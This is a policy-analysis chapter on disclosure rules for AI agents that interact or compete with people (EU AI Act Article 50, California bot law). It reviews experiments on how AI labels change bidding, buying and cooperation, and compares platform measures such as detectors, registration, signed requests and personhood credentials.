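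Providers don't have to disclose AI when its use would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly and wants "almost no doubt left". A computer-controlled character in a single-player video game can qualify, since no other person could be playing. By the same reasoning, a bot in an online game with human players generally wouldn't.

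A notice in a site's terms and conditions isn't enough either, nor is a general statement that the site uses AI. webDiplomacy's notice about AI research would therefore not have been enough when Meta entered its agent Cicero in the site's Diplomacy league. But Meta might have been exempt, because the Act doesn't apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human, and Meta wanted to learn something similar about an AI that communicates in writing.

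The Commission also wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for. This seems to go well beyond the text of Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are interacting with AI. An agent negotiating to buy land for a company would have to reveal the buyer, which is the information Disney hid from landowners in Florida.

A provider often can't know in advance whether its agent will interact with people. In that case, the Commission says the agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. Conventus Law, commenting on a draft with much the same rule, called the rule a meaningful expansion and noted that the Act never uses the word "agent".

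The EU published its final code of practice on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary practical guidance. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes and some published text. It doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI, so an agent's maker can't rely on it to show compliance with that duty.

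### Labels on clicks and payments

Many of an AI agent's online actions, such as paying for an order or clicking "like", produce no text or pictures. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argued before the code was final that these actions need labels too. Its *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* argues that an agent's web requests and browser actions are plausibly "outputs" under Article 50(2), which requires the outputs of AI systems to be marked, and that providers could mark them by adding metadata. The marks would help people distinguish AI activity from human opinion. Without them, a thousand likes from agents could make an unpopular post look popular.

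GovAI also argued that labels must be verifiable, based on the article's requirement that marking be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Anyone can add the words "sent by company X's agent" to a web request, so the recipient must be able to check who created the label and whether someone altered it. Such a label would amount to an agent credential, a verifiable digital mark showing that an action comes from an AI agent and whose agent it is.

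Article 50(2) covers systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. A payment fits none of these categories well. The web request behind it consists of characters, so it might count as text, but that stretches the ordinary meaning of AI-generated text a long way.

The Commission rejected this reading in its guidelines. It says actions such as web requests and browser actions need no mark because they aren't meant for people to perceive directly. This reason fits a payment better than a like, because people don't read the web request that delivers a like but do see the number of likes go up. However, the Commission separately exempts short sequences of numbers or symbols, which would include a like count.

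On balance, the Commission's reading fits the Act's text better. GovAI's practical argument still holds, since unlabelled clicks can mislead people as much as unlabelled comments, but lawmakers would probably need to amend the Act to cover clicks. GovAI admits that labels on everything could become useless if most online activity came from AI, a problem trading venues already have with the algorithm flag.

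### Four competitors that never converse

These laws are hardest to apply when a competitor does not converse with anyone. The table shows the likely result for four undisclosed AI agents, assuming each law applies where the agent operates. It omits SB 1159 because none of the four agents deals with a government agency. No court appears to have decided a similar case, so the results are interpretations of the laws' text.

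| Competitor | California's bot law | AB 410, if it had passed | Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker bot | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Program entered in a coding contest | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Agent that sends freelance proposals | Covered only if it also deceives the client about the content | Covered, unless a person oversees it | Covered, unless a person reviews and sends each proposal |
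| Agent that orders from an online shop | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

A poker bot interacts with people and hides that it is a bot, but California's law applies only if there is also an attempt to encourage a purchase or sale. A bet is not ordinarily considered a purchase or a sale. A bluff deceives opponents about the bot's cards, but poker players expect that from each other. Under AB 410, the result would have depended on whether a bet "communicates" something. The bill's earlier draft used "interacts", which would have covered the bot more clearly.

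A poker bot and its opponents respond to each other's bets, which fits the European Commission's description of an exchange of actions. But a bot that follows fixed rules may not legally be AI, in which case Article 50 of the EU AI Act would not cover it, even though it would cover a more sophisticated bot doing the same thing. Poker rooms already ban bots, and an operator who ignores the ban has little reason to obey a disclosure rule. Article 50 could be more useful against a company that sells poker bots, because the company is the provider and is easier to find than its customers.

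Hobbyists may have obligations too. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the exemption doesn't cover providers' duties. Someone who builds a game bot and runs it for fun, as Jaxcalibur's developer did, could be a provider. The guidelines discuss companies and other organisations that build AI for their own use, but give no example of a hobbyist.

A contest entry is the clearest case that these laws don't cover. It goes to software that runs the program and calculates a score, and the other entrants see only a name and a number in the standings. California's law applies only when a bot communicates or interacts with a person, and Article 50(1) applies only when a system interacts directly with one. The Commission also exempts source code from marking under Article 50(2), so the submitted program needs no hidden mark. Sakana AI's agent competed on AtCoder as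 "fishylene", and that account name would not have violated any of these laws.

A contest in illustration or essay writing is different, because providers must mark AI-generated images and text and offer a way to detect the marks, which judges could use to check entries. But a mark on one picture in a video game wouldn't show how much of the game AI had made, which the organiser of the Atari Homebrew Awards needed to know.

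The freelance agent comes closest to what California's legislators had in mind, since it tries to sell a client a service. It probably breaks the law if its account is almost fully automated and it falsely claims to have completed ten similar jobs, but probably doesn't if its proposal misleads the client only by implying that a person wrote it. AB 410 would have required a label in both cases. At $1,000 per violation, sending 180 unlabelled proposals could have cost the agent's operator $180,000 if each counted as a separate violation.

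Article 50(1) can apply even if the agent doesn't hold a conversation. The Commission counts a single exchange as interaction, includes AI messages meant to prompt a response, and lists negotiating and concluding contracts among the tasks the article covers. A freelancer who properly reviews each proposal and sends it personally is the one dealing with the client, so the disclosure duty doesn't apply. Clicking "approve" 180 times without reading shouldn't count as review, because the Commission warns against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure.

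An agent that only bids prices in an online auction is a harder case. Its bid doesn't deceive anyone about its content, so California's law doesn't seem to apply. Article 50(1) might apply, because rival bidders see the price and may respond with their own, much as poker players do. But they are responding to a number through the auction site, and the guidelines don't make clear whether that interaction is direct enough.

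The shopping agent deals mainly with a website. In California the shop could count as the "person" on the other side, because the law's definition includes companies, but an order for a toothbrush is genuine and deceives the shop only about who clicked the button. The user's account also may not count as a bot if the user does most of the shopping.

The Commission says Article 50(1) can cover "executing purchases", but only if the agent interacts with people in the process. An automated checkout involves nobody except the agent's own user, who must be told at key steps, such as authorising the purchase, that they are dealing with AI. Article 50 would therefore probably permit Perplexity's decision not to identify its shopping agent to Amazon's website. If the agent later wrote to a human seller to ask for a refund, it would have to identify itself.

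## Two experiments on telling people they face an AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with AI, but mostly lets providers choose the wording. Two experiments from 2026 tested how such information affects people when money is at stake. In one, people bid against AI agents in an auction. In the other, people and an AI designed computer games, and buyers decided how much to pay for the games.

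People may compete differently against an AI agent because of how it plays, for example if it hardly ever gives up. They may also react to what they have read about it, whatever it does. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, call the first an opponent effect and the second an information effect. To remove an opponent effect, a platform has to change the agent or exclude it, but it can change an information effect by rewording what people read about the agent.

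Simply comparing bids against a declared human with bids against a declared AI can't separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the AI's play. If people bid 60 points against the human and 40 against the AI, the AI's play could explain all of the difference or none of it.

### An auction in which both sides pay

Ferraz and Houf recruited 1,395 UK residents through Prolific and had them play in pairs. Of the 1,033 pairs, 362 were two people and 671 were a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds.

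In each round, two players bid for a prize of 100 points, raising the highest bid in steps of 5. Either player could raise at any time, even when already ahead. The round ended when the player behind conceded or did nothing for ten seconds. Both players then paid their own last bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. If the last bids were 60 and 55, the winner gained 40 points and the loser lost 55.

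Under these rules, another raise can look worthwhile however high the price already is, because each raise adds only 10 points to what a player will pay and offers a chance at the 100-point prize. Suppose a player has bid 95 and the opponent has bid 100. Conceding would cost the player 95 points, while bidding 105 and winning would cost only 5 after the prize. If the player raises, the opponent must choose between losing 100 points and bidding 110 in the hope of losing only 10. In 14.2% of pairs, the average closing price over the 30 rounds was above 100.

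The median pair's average was 50, which is also worse than it sounds. If the winner bids P and the loser stops one step below, their combined earnings are

100 − P − (P − 5) = 105 − 2P,

which is positive only if P is below 52.5. At a price of 50, the two players have 5 points to share between them. They could do far better by taking turns. If each let the other win with a bid of 5 in half the rounds, both would finish with 15 × 95 = 1,425 points, worth £2.85 on top of the fixed fee of £2.10. A negative balance didn't reduce the fee, so a player who was already deep in debt had little to lose by bidding recklessly.

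### True descriptions and different opponents

Before the auction, each participant read a short description of the opponent. It said the opponent was a human, "an AI", an AI "trained to imitate humans" or an AI "trained to play optimally", or that the opponent was equally likely to be either of two types. Some participants read only that they would face "an opponent". Every description was true, so someone told that the opponent was equally likely to be a human or an AI could meet either.

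Ferraz and Houf trained both agents on about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of people. One agent learned to copy typical play. The other was "trained to play optimally", which meant only that its training gave more weight to decisions that had earned more than usual. In practice, the two agents played much alike.

The same opponent appeared under several descriptions, and most descriptions went with more than one kind of opponent. This allowed a regression to separate the two effects:

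price = α + β × actual opponent + γ × opponents mentioned + ε.

Here α is the median price, 56.2 points, when people faced a human described only as "an opponent". Each kind of agent has its own β, the change in price when people face that agent instead of a human. Each type of opponent has its own γ, the change when the description says the opponent is or might be that type. The last term, ε, covers everything else. Ferraz and Houf estimated medians because a few runaway auctions would have dominated the averages.

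Mentioning a human raised the median price by 6.7 points, or 6.7% of the prize, while mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8 points. Facing either agent lowered it by 9.3 points, regardless of the description. The table adds up these estimates for five situations.

| Description | Actual opponent | Predicted median price |
|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | Human | 56.2 |
| "a human" | Human | 56.2 + 6.7 = 62.9 |
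| "an opponent" | Either agent | 56.2 − 9.3 = 46.9 |
| Human or "optimal" AI | "Optimal" AI | 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 44.8 |
| "Optimal" AI | "Optimal" AI | 56.2 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 38.1 |

A researcher who compared only the second and last rows would find a drop of 24.8 points. According to the regression, the descriptions account for 15.5 of those points and the agent for 9.3.

Neither the plain label "an AI" nor "trained to imitate humans" had a detectable effect. The estimate for the plain label was a drop of 3.2 points, but its p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true drop could be as large as the one for the "optimal" label.

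### Raising while ahead

The descriptions changed how often players raised again when they were already ahead, but not how often they raised when they were behind, which is when players fall into the trap. The typical player raised again while ahead about 0.6 times more per round if the description mentioned a human, and 0.7 times less if it mentioned an "optimal" AI. Ferraz and Houf suggest that people may feel more competitive towards a person and see little point in pushing against an optimal machine, but their data can't settle whether this is the reason.

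Many people doubted the descriptions, at least by the end. After the last round, participants could earn 15p by guessing correctly whether they had faced a human or an AI, and 61.4% of those who had been told they would face a human guessed AI. They may have believed the description at first and changed their minds over the 30 rounds. About 90% of people who had faced an agent guessed AI, but so did 67% of those who had faced a human. Losing players may not believe a platform that truthfully promises human opponents.

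Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9% of human pairs but in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, even though prices were lower against agents. Two people sometimes settled into taking turns at low prices. The agents had few examples of this to learn from, because both players finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 pairs in their training data. The agents also never conceded when they were only one step behind, so a person who bid 5 and waited for the agent to give way would never win the round. A developer could easily change that rule. The 5.1% figure applies to these two agents, and a better-designed agent might take turns more readily than people do.

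Ferraz and Houf tested the descriptions in separate sessions on different days. The session in which participants were told they would face a human ran first, in February, and every session whose description mentioned an "optimal" AI ran between 19 and 22 March 2026. Participants may have differed between sessions in ways that affected their bidding, which could explain some of the information effect.

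The exact percentages probably wouldn't carry over to a real platform. Participants met the same opponent 30 times, couldn't leave for another auction and watched the opponent's spending as it happened. Freelancers also lose time or fees on failed proposals, but they usually can't see what their rivals have spent, so they are less likely to push each other to spend more step by step. The effect of wording more plausibly extends to other settings. An auction site that keeps what bidders pay would have reason to choose whichever true description makes them spend most.

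### A market for games designed by people and by an AI

In the second experiment, the AI was a rival seller. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 participants in the United States and more than 1,600 computer games.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent three messages to an AI coding agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which rewrote the game each time. They could play each version before asking for more changes. For the AI's own games, another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, wrote a single paragraph describing a better game, and the same coding agent built it. Sonnet couldn't test the result or ask for changes. AI wrote the code for every game, so the people's assisted entries and the AI's autonomous ones differed in who had the ideas.

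The same 296 people then became buyers. In the second study, 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals designed games but didn't buy any. In the third, 549 new participants only bought games.

A buyer tried a new game and the plain game it was based on, then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new one for at least another minute. A computer drew a random price. If the price was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid it and played the new game. Otherwise the buyer played the plain one for free. Buyers had a reason to state their true maximum, because someone who values the game at 40 cents may have to pay 55 if they state 60, and may miss the chance to buy it for 30 if they state 20. Designers could earn their buyer's stated maximum as a bonus, so they had a reason to please buyers too.

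In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Buyers in the third study also preferred the AI's games, and were willing to pay an average of 35 cents for the professionals'. They rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished than the professionals' or the amateurs'. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that the AI came up with more ideas. Its one message averaged 235 words, compared with 89 for a professional's three messages combined and 60 for an amateur's.

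The designers didn't expect this result. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that its game would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the idea, before playing the game. People deciding whether to enter a contest open to AI agents could make the same mistake. A notice that AI agents are taking part wouldn't correct it, but a record of those agents' past results might.

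Two-thirds of the amateurs and some of the professionals watched the AI design a game between their own attempts. Watching led them to make games that buyers found more creative and more polished, but those games still sold for less than the AI's. The designers also took slightly less pride in them.

### What the labels did to prices

Conlon and Schwardmann randomly chose which buyers learned whether a person or an AI had designed each game. Across the first and third studies, buyers who didn't know were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's. Buyers who did know still preferred the AI's games, and were willing to pay 6.0 cents more for them.

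The evidence that the label made no difference is weaker. The two premiums differ by 0.8 cents, and the p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about 6 cents. In the first study alone, the premium was 11.8 cents without labels and 7.5 cents with them. That gap could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a real preference for human work.

Buyers who saw no labels couldn't tell the games apart. In the third study, they estimated a 59.3% chance that a person had designed the AI's games and a 58.2% chance that a person had designed the human-made ones. Buyers who saw labels later remembered the labels correctly for 92.8% of games, so they hadn't overlooked them. Whether the human designer would receive the money also made no detectable difference.

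AI had coded every game in the experiment, so the labels distinguished "a person who worked with an AI" from "an AI on its own". We can therefore learn little from it about the fans of hand-coded Atari games, or about a client on Fiverr who wants no AI in a logo.

Buyers also compared each game only with the plain original, so an AI-designed game couldn't take a sale from a person. In a shop where buyers must choose between an AI's game and a person's, a designer whose game is worth 10 cents less may lose the whole sale. Buyers had tried each game before naming a price, too. A client who orders a logo has to judge the seller before seeing the work, so a label could matter more to that client.

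### Hidden and declared machines in 2019

Two studies from 2019 found much larger drawbacks to disclosure. In the first, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting, whatever the other does.

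About half of the participants played with a person and half with a bot. The researchers told some of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. This let them separate the same two effects that Ferraz and Houf did, though it required deceiving people. Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with a person. But believing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled the bot's advantage.

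This prejudice persisted through fifty rounds of play. Telling another 190 people that players do better when they treat the bot as a human didn't remove it either. Part of the apparent effect of the label may have come from the bot's algorithm, which lowered its target payoff when people defected and then became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The target fell further when the bot was identified as a bot.

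Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied real sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves as bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they did so before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the bot identified itself later in the call, and among customers with more experience of AI. Late disclosure may have given customers time to judge the bot by what it said, but it also withheld the information while they were forming that judgement, when they might most have wanted it.

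### Later tests of the penalty

Researchers often call people's reluctance to cooperate with machines the "machine penalty". Later experiments have replicated it in some games but not in others.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested how people respond to being told they face an AI in an experiment with 3,552 people. ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of other participants, who still received the money. People cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 49% of the time when ChatGPT decided for their partner and 56% when the partner decided. In another game, 62% trusted ChatGPT's decision and 74% trusted a person's. The design may have exaggerated these gaps because each participant gave separate answers for a human and the AI, which encourages people to treat the two differently.

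When people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had made a decision, they behaved much as they did towards a person. A general notice that some players may be AI might therefore reduce cooperation only slightly. But like webDiplomacy's notice, it wouldn't help anyone decide which player to trust.

An AI label can reduce what an agent earns for the person it represents. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of 72.5p a round, about 18% less than the 87.9p earned by players labelled as human.

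Other players left the "AIs" out of a few more deals, but most of the gap came from giving them smaller shares. Describing the AI as independent or as acting for a person made no clear difference. No AI took part, so the effect came only from what players were told. A buyer who sends a labelled agent might therefore get worse terms than one who sends a hidden agent, which gives operators a reason to hide theirs. But a real agent may bargain better than a person and make up the loss.

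*When Trust Collides* (2025) also reports that people cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when their partner was presented as human than when it was presented as a language model or a simpler AI.

Other experiments suggest that an agent can overcome the penalty through its behaviour. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave language models three personalities and had 1,152 people exchange messages and then play the prisoner's dilemma with either an agent or another person. People cooperated with the "fair" agents, which sometimes broke their promises, about as much as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and even with agents that always cooperated. The main results were the same when the researchers withheld the labels identifying partners as human or AI, so the agents' behaviour probably mattered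 more than their identity.

Conversation may help as well. In a laboratory experiment with 234 people, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found that people cooperated with a declared AI in 49% of rounds without chat and 84% when they could chat once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although this gap may be due to chance. The experiment shows no penalty for the AI once people can talk, but it can't show that talking removed one, because no one played another person without chat.

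The penalty can also depend on the rules of the game. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues found in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* that it disappeared when players could both reward and punish each other, though neither was enough alone. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people got only anonymous feedback about their group as a whole, and cooperation was predicted by the group's behaviour rather than the partners' labels.

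### Why a label matters in some settings

What people were deciding helps explain the pattern. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies that compared human partners with equally capable artificial ones. People were clearly less generous and helpful towards the artificial partners, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their strategic choices in economic games differed by 0.09 and their performance on tasks by 0.01, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The studies were found in early 2024, so most used weaker AI than people meet today.

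People share money fairly, or pass up a chance to exploit a partner, partly out of goodwill, and many seem to feel they owe a machine less of it. This could explain the smaller shares in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game. The buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market were mostly judging how much they would enjoy a game, which had little to do with goodwill towards its designer.

Those buyers had also played the game. Luo and colleagues' customers had to decide whether to accept a sales offer, probably with little to go on except the call itself, so they may have judged the offer partly by who was calling. A label should matter less when people have better evidence, which fits the smaller drop when the bot identified itself later in the call. But a label can still matter after people have evidence about a partner, as it did over the 50 rounds of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment.

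In the auction, neither player had much reason for goodwill, and the description seems to have mattered because of what it implied about the contest. A bidder who is told that the opponent was "trained to play optimally" has reason to think that pushing may be pointless, but learns very little about how it will bid from being told only that it is "an AI". By the same logic, a chess player may learn more from a bot's rating than from the fact that it is a bot.

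Growing familiarity with AI may also have weakened the penalty since 2019, but the evidence is mixed. Luo and colleagues found a smaller drop among customers with experience of AI, while Dvorak and colleagues found that experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. The newer experiments used different games and much better AI, so comparing them with the older ones can't isolate the effect of familiarity.

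Almost all of these experiments prevent participants from going elsewhere, which is one of the main ways people can respond to a label on a real platform. Participants in the auction couldn't refuse to play an "optimal" machine, and those in the prisoner's dilemma couldn't ask for a human partner. A poker player who sees a bot label can leave the table, but experiments without that option can't measure how many people would. Some people might welcome the machine, since Zhou and colleagues found that in contests and other opposed interactions, people were more satisfied with artificial opponents than with human ones.

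## Whether platforms can tell people and AI agents apart

In the experiments on disclosure, the researchers knew which players were machines because they had put them there. A real platform often has to rely on operators to declare their agents, and many will do so only if they expect to lose more than they gain by hiding them.

Suppose an operator gains G by passing an agent off as a person. If the platform catches the agent with probability q and the operator then loses L, hiding pays on average whenever

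G > q × L.

Suppose an operator gains $500 a year by hiding an agent, and the chance of detection is one in ten. If a banned operator loses only the few minutes it takes to open another account, it will hide the agent. If a ban would cost it $10,000 in future earnings, the expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the gain from hiding.

EU trading firms have little to gain by mislabelling an algorithm, since rivals never see the label, and they risk serious trouble with regulators. Freelancers who label a proposal as AI-written may not win the job. A poker bot's operator would lose the whole business by disclosing the bot. Smogon's registry will depend on hobbyists who want to operate openly. Platforms can make hiding an agent riskier by catching more of them or by making bans harder to evade.

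### What a detector's flag means

Suppose 10,000 people enter an online contest and 2% of them, or 200, secretly use AI. A test catches 90% of these 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800:

200 × 0.90 = 180 AI users flagged

9,800 × 0.01 = 98 innocent people flagged

The test flags 278 people, of whom 98, or 35%, are innocent. It also misses 20 AI users. The 1% error rate is the share of innocent people who get flagged, but an organiser could easily take it to mean that each flag is 99% certain.

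The same test gives very different results if more or fewer people cheat.

| Hidden AI users among 10,000 entrants | AI users flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |

An organiser usually doesn't know which row applies. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) cites an analysis by Bassett and colleagues that applied the same error rates to student essays. In that analysis, the chance that AI wrote a flagged essay ranged from under 50% to over 95%, depending on how many students used AI.

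False flags also accumulate over repeated contests. If errors were independent from one contest to the next, an honest person who entered 50 a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring flags from two independent tests would still catch 162 of the 200 AI users and would flag only about one innocent person. But two tests that react to the same plain writing style aren't independent, so the second flag may add little evidence.

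AI-text detectors sometimes disagree. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 of them on 135,389 academic documents, each before and after professional editing. Editing lowered the AI score on some detectors and raised it on others. An honest writer's chance of being falsely accused may therefore depend on which detector the organiser uses.

### Evidence on false accusations

Much of the evidence comes from universities, which have run AI detectors on large amounts of student writing. Washington State University cancelled its Turnitin detector in February 2026. Davis (2026), its vice provost, wrote in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that the university had checked 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024. He estimated from a 1% error rate, not a count of actual errors, that the software had wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them. The estimate assumes that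 people wrote nearly all of the work.

Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's cases about AI use ended in "not responsible" because the accuser had offered no evidence except a detector's output. Some of those students may have used AI, but a score alone couldn't show it. The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped the same detector in September 2025. Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that the software had more than once rated human writing as 100% AI-generated in Waterloo's own tests.

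A post in Washington State's faculty forum, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complained that the university had cancelled its Turnitin AI detector without warning and given faculty too little help with "substantial unauthorized AI use", especially in online and writing-heavy courses. Without a detector, honest students in those courses are more exposed to competition from hidden AI.

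AI detectors wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, cautions that this result may not apply to current detectors. Some newer ones do seem much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays that predated ChatGPT, and found that they very rarely labelled an essay "AI". But GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident results.

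A ban on all AI help is harder to enforce than a ban on only fully AI-written entries, because a contest with the broader ban can't ignore those weaker flags. AtCoder had trouble even defining which help to permit. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a similar problem with lightly edited text, which can count either as AI writing or as a person's work with assistance. A detector's error rate depends on which definition the rules adopt.

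People who try to avoid detection often succeed. Mount Royal University cites a 2024 study in which seven detectors averaged 39.5% accuracy on AI text, and simple changes to the text lowered that by 17.4 percentage points. A detector may therefore flag careless users and some innocent people while missing the most determined cheats.

An accused person also has little evidence to dispute. Goldbach (2026), who used to build plagiarism detectors, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a copied paragraph has a source both sides can read, while an AI score does not. Chess sites and poker rooms have more evidence because they can examine thousands of an account's decisions, but a contest may have only one essay or program from each entrant.

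### Supervised events

Schnell distinguishes classifying a finished text from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. To certify this, an organiser can check each competitor's identity at the door, supply or inspect the computers, restrict internet access and watch the room.

A supervised, in-person round gives good evidence that the person did the work, though someone could still cheat with a well-hidden phone. It can't show that the same person's online results were honest. Suppose a contest invites the top 100 of its 10,000 online entrants to a final, and 30 of them had secretly used AI. Those 30 will probably do badly in the final, but they will already have taken places from 30 honest entrants. The organiser could recheck the online entries of anyone who does far worse under supervision, although some people play badly because they are nervous or tired.

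Competitors have to give their names and let people watch them, but for many, travel is the bigger burden. A student who can enter a free online contest from home may not be able to afford a flight to Tokyo.

AtCoder and the hacking contest LakeCTF hold their finals in person. Universities are also moving toward in-person assessment. Mount Royal University, for example, recommends writing in class and having students defend their work aloud. But Goldbach cites research published in November 2026 by England's higher-education regulator and the charity Advance HE, which found that "a significant proportion" of assessments are still unsupervised.

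### Mandatory registration

A platform can also require operators to register their agents. The operator names the account the agent will use and accepts responsibility for it. The platform then labels the account or keeps it out of certain matches.

Registration shows only which accounts somebody has declared to be agents. Platforms still need some way to detect undeclared agents, because an unregistered account doesn't necessarily belong to a person. The advantage of registration is that only operators have to give personal information, and everyone else can stay anonymous.

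Platforms can have operators register their AI agents. Lichess has such a system for chess bots, Smogon plans one, and EU trading firms must tell regulators that they use algorithms. Operators are more likely to register if they get something for it, such as willing opponents or faster access to data. If a platform bans agents, as eBay does, presumably no operator would register one.

### Signed web requests

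Amazon wanted Perplexity's shopping agent to identify itself through the user-agent string, but any program can put any name in that string. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a draft standard for agents that sign their requests. The authors work at Google and at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The system works in four steps:

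1. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. When the agent contacts a site, it uses the private key to sign a short message that includes the site's name, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site can treat the address as the agent's name, and allow, limit or block the agent.

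A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a given address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse the signature until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another.

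As Meunier and Major write, a site cannot tell from a missing signature whether a request is automated or human. Honest agents would be easy to recognise by their signatures, but sites would still have to tell other agents from people as they do now. An entrant in a programming contest could also have an agent write the solution and then submit it from an ordinary browser, in which case the site would see no signature.

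Signing makes an agent less anonymous because anyone can look up its key. To protect users, Meunier and Major advise that keys represent a company or a role, not a particular person. A shop may therefore learn from a signature which company's agent has arrived but not which customer sent it. This is not enough on its own for contests and ticket sales, where a platform needs to know whether 100 agents work for 100 people or for one.

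The standard was still a draft in late 2026, but Cloudflare already checks such signatures, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a related draft from the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet. It would let agents publish a card with their identity, their purpose and how many requests to expect.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential takes the opposite approach and identifies the people. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed the idea under that name in 2024. An issuer first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The check can use biometrics, such as a face or iris scan, or the applicant's ties to other people, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The applicant then stores the credential, usually on a phone.

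When a person joins a platform, their phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. In a well-designed system, the platform also receives a code that stays the same whenever that person returns but can't be matched with their code on any other platform. The platform can then refuse to give the same person a second account without learning their name.

This would help most where one operator runs many accounts. In the earlier ticket example, 60 resellers, each with 100 accounts, competed with 4,000 fans for 1,000 tickets, so each fan had a 10% chance. Allowing one entry per person would cut the number of entries from 10,000 to 4,060 and raise each fan's chance to about 25%. Resellers could still pay other people to lend them credentials, but that would cost more than opening accounts.

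A personhood credential can't prove that the person does the work. A verified person may still have an AI agent choose every chess move or write every proposal. The credential mainly makes a ban harder to escape, which raises L in the formula above and can deter cheats even if detection stays weak. But it also makes a false accusation more harmful, since the 98 innocent people in the contest couldn't come back either. A platform that adopts these credentials should demand better evidence before it bans anyone.

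Even if platforms learn very little, the issuer may need sensitive data to make sure nobody gets two credentials. People without identity documents, or who refuse a scan, could lose access to contests and work.

Proofs of personhood are still in the early stages of adoption. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues them to people who let a device scan their irises, and regulators in several countries have restricted it. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which could eventually support similar proofs. No major contest or freelance site seems to require a credential that proves someone is a person without revealing their name. HackerOne and Prolific use ordinary identity checks, which make bans harder to escape but give users less privacy.

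### When to require disclosure

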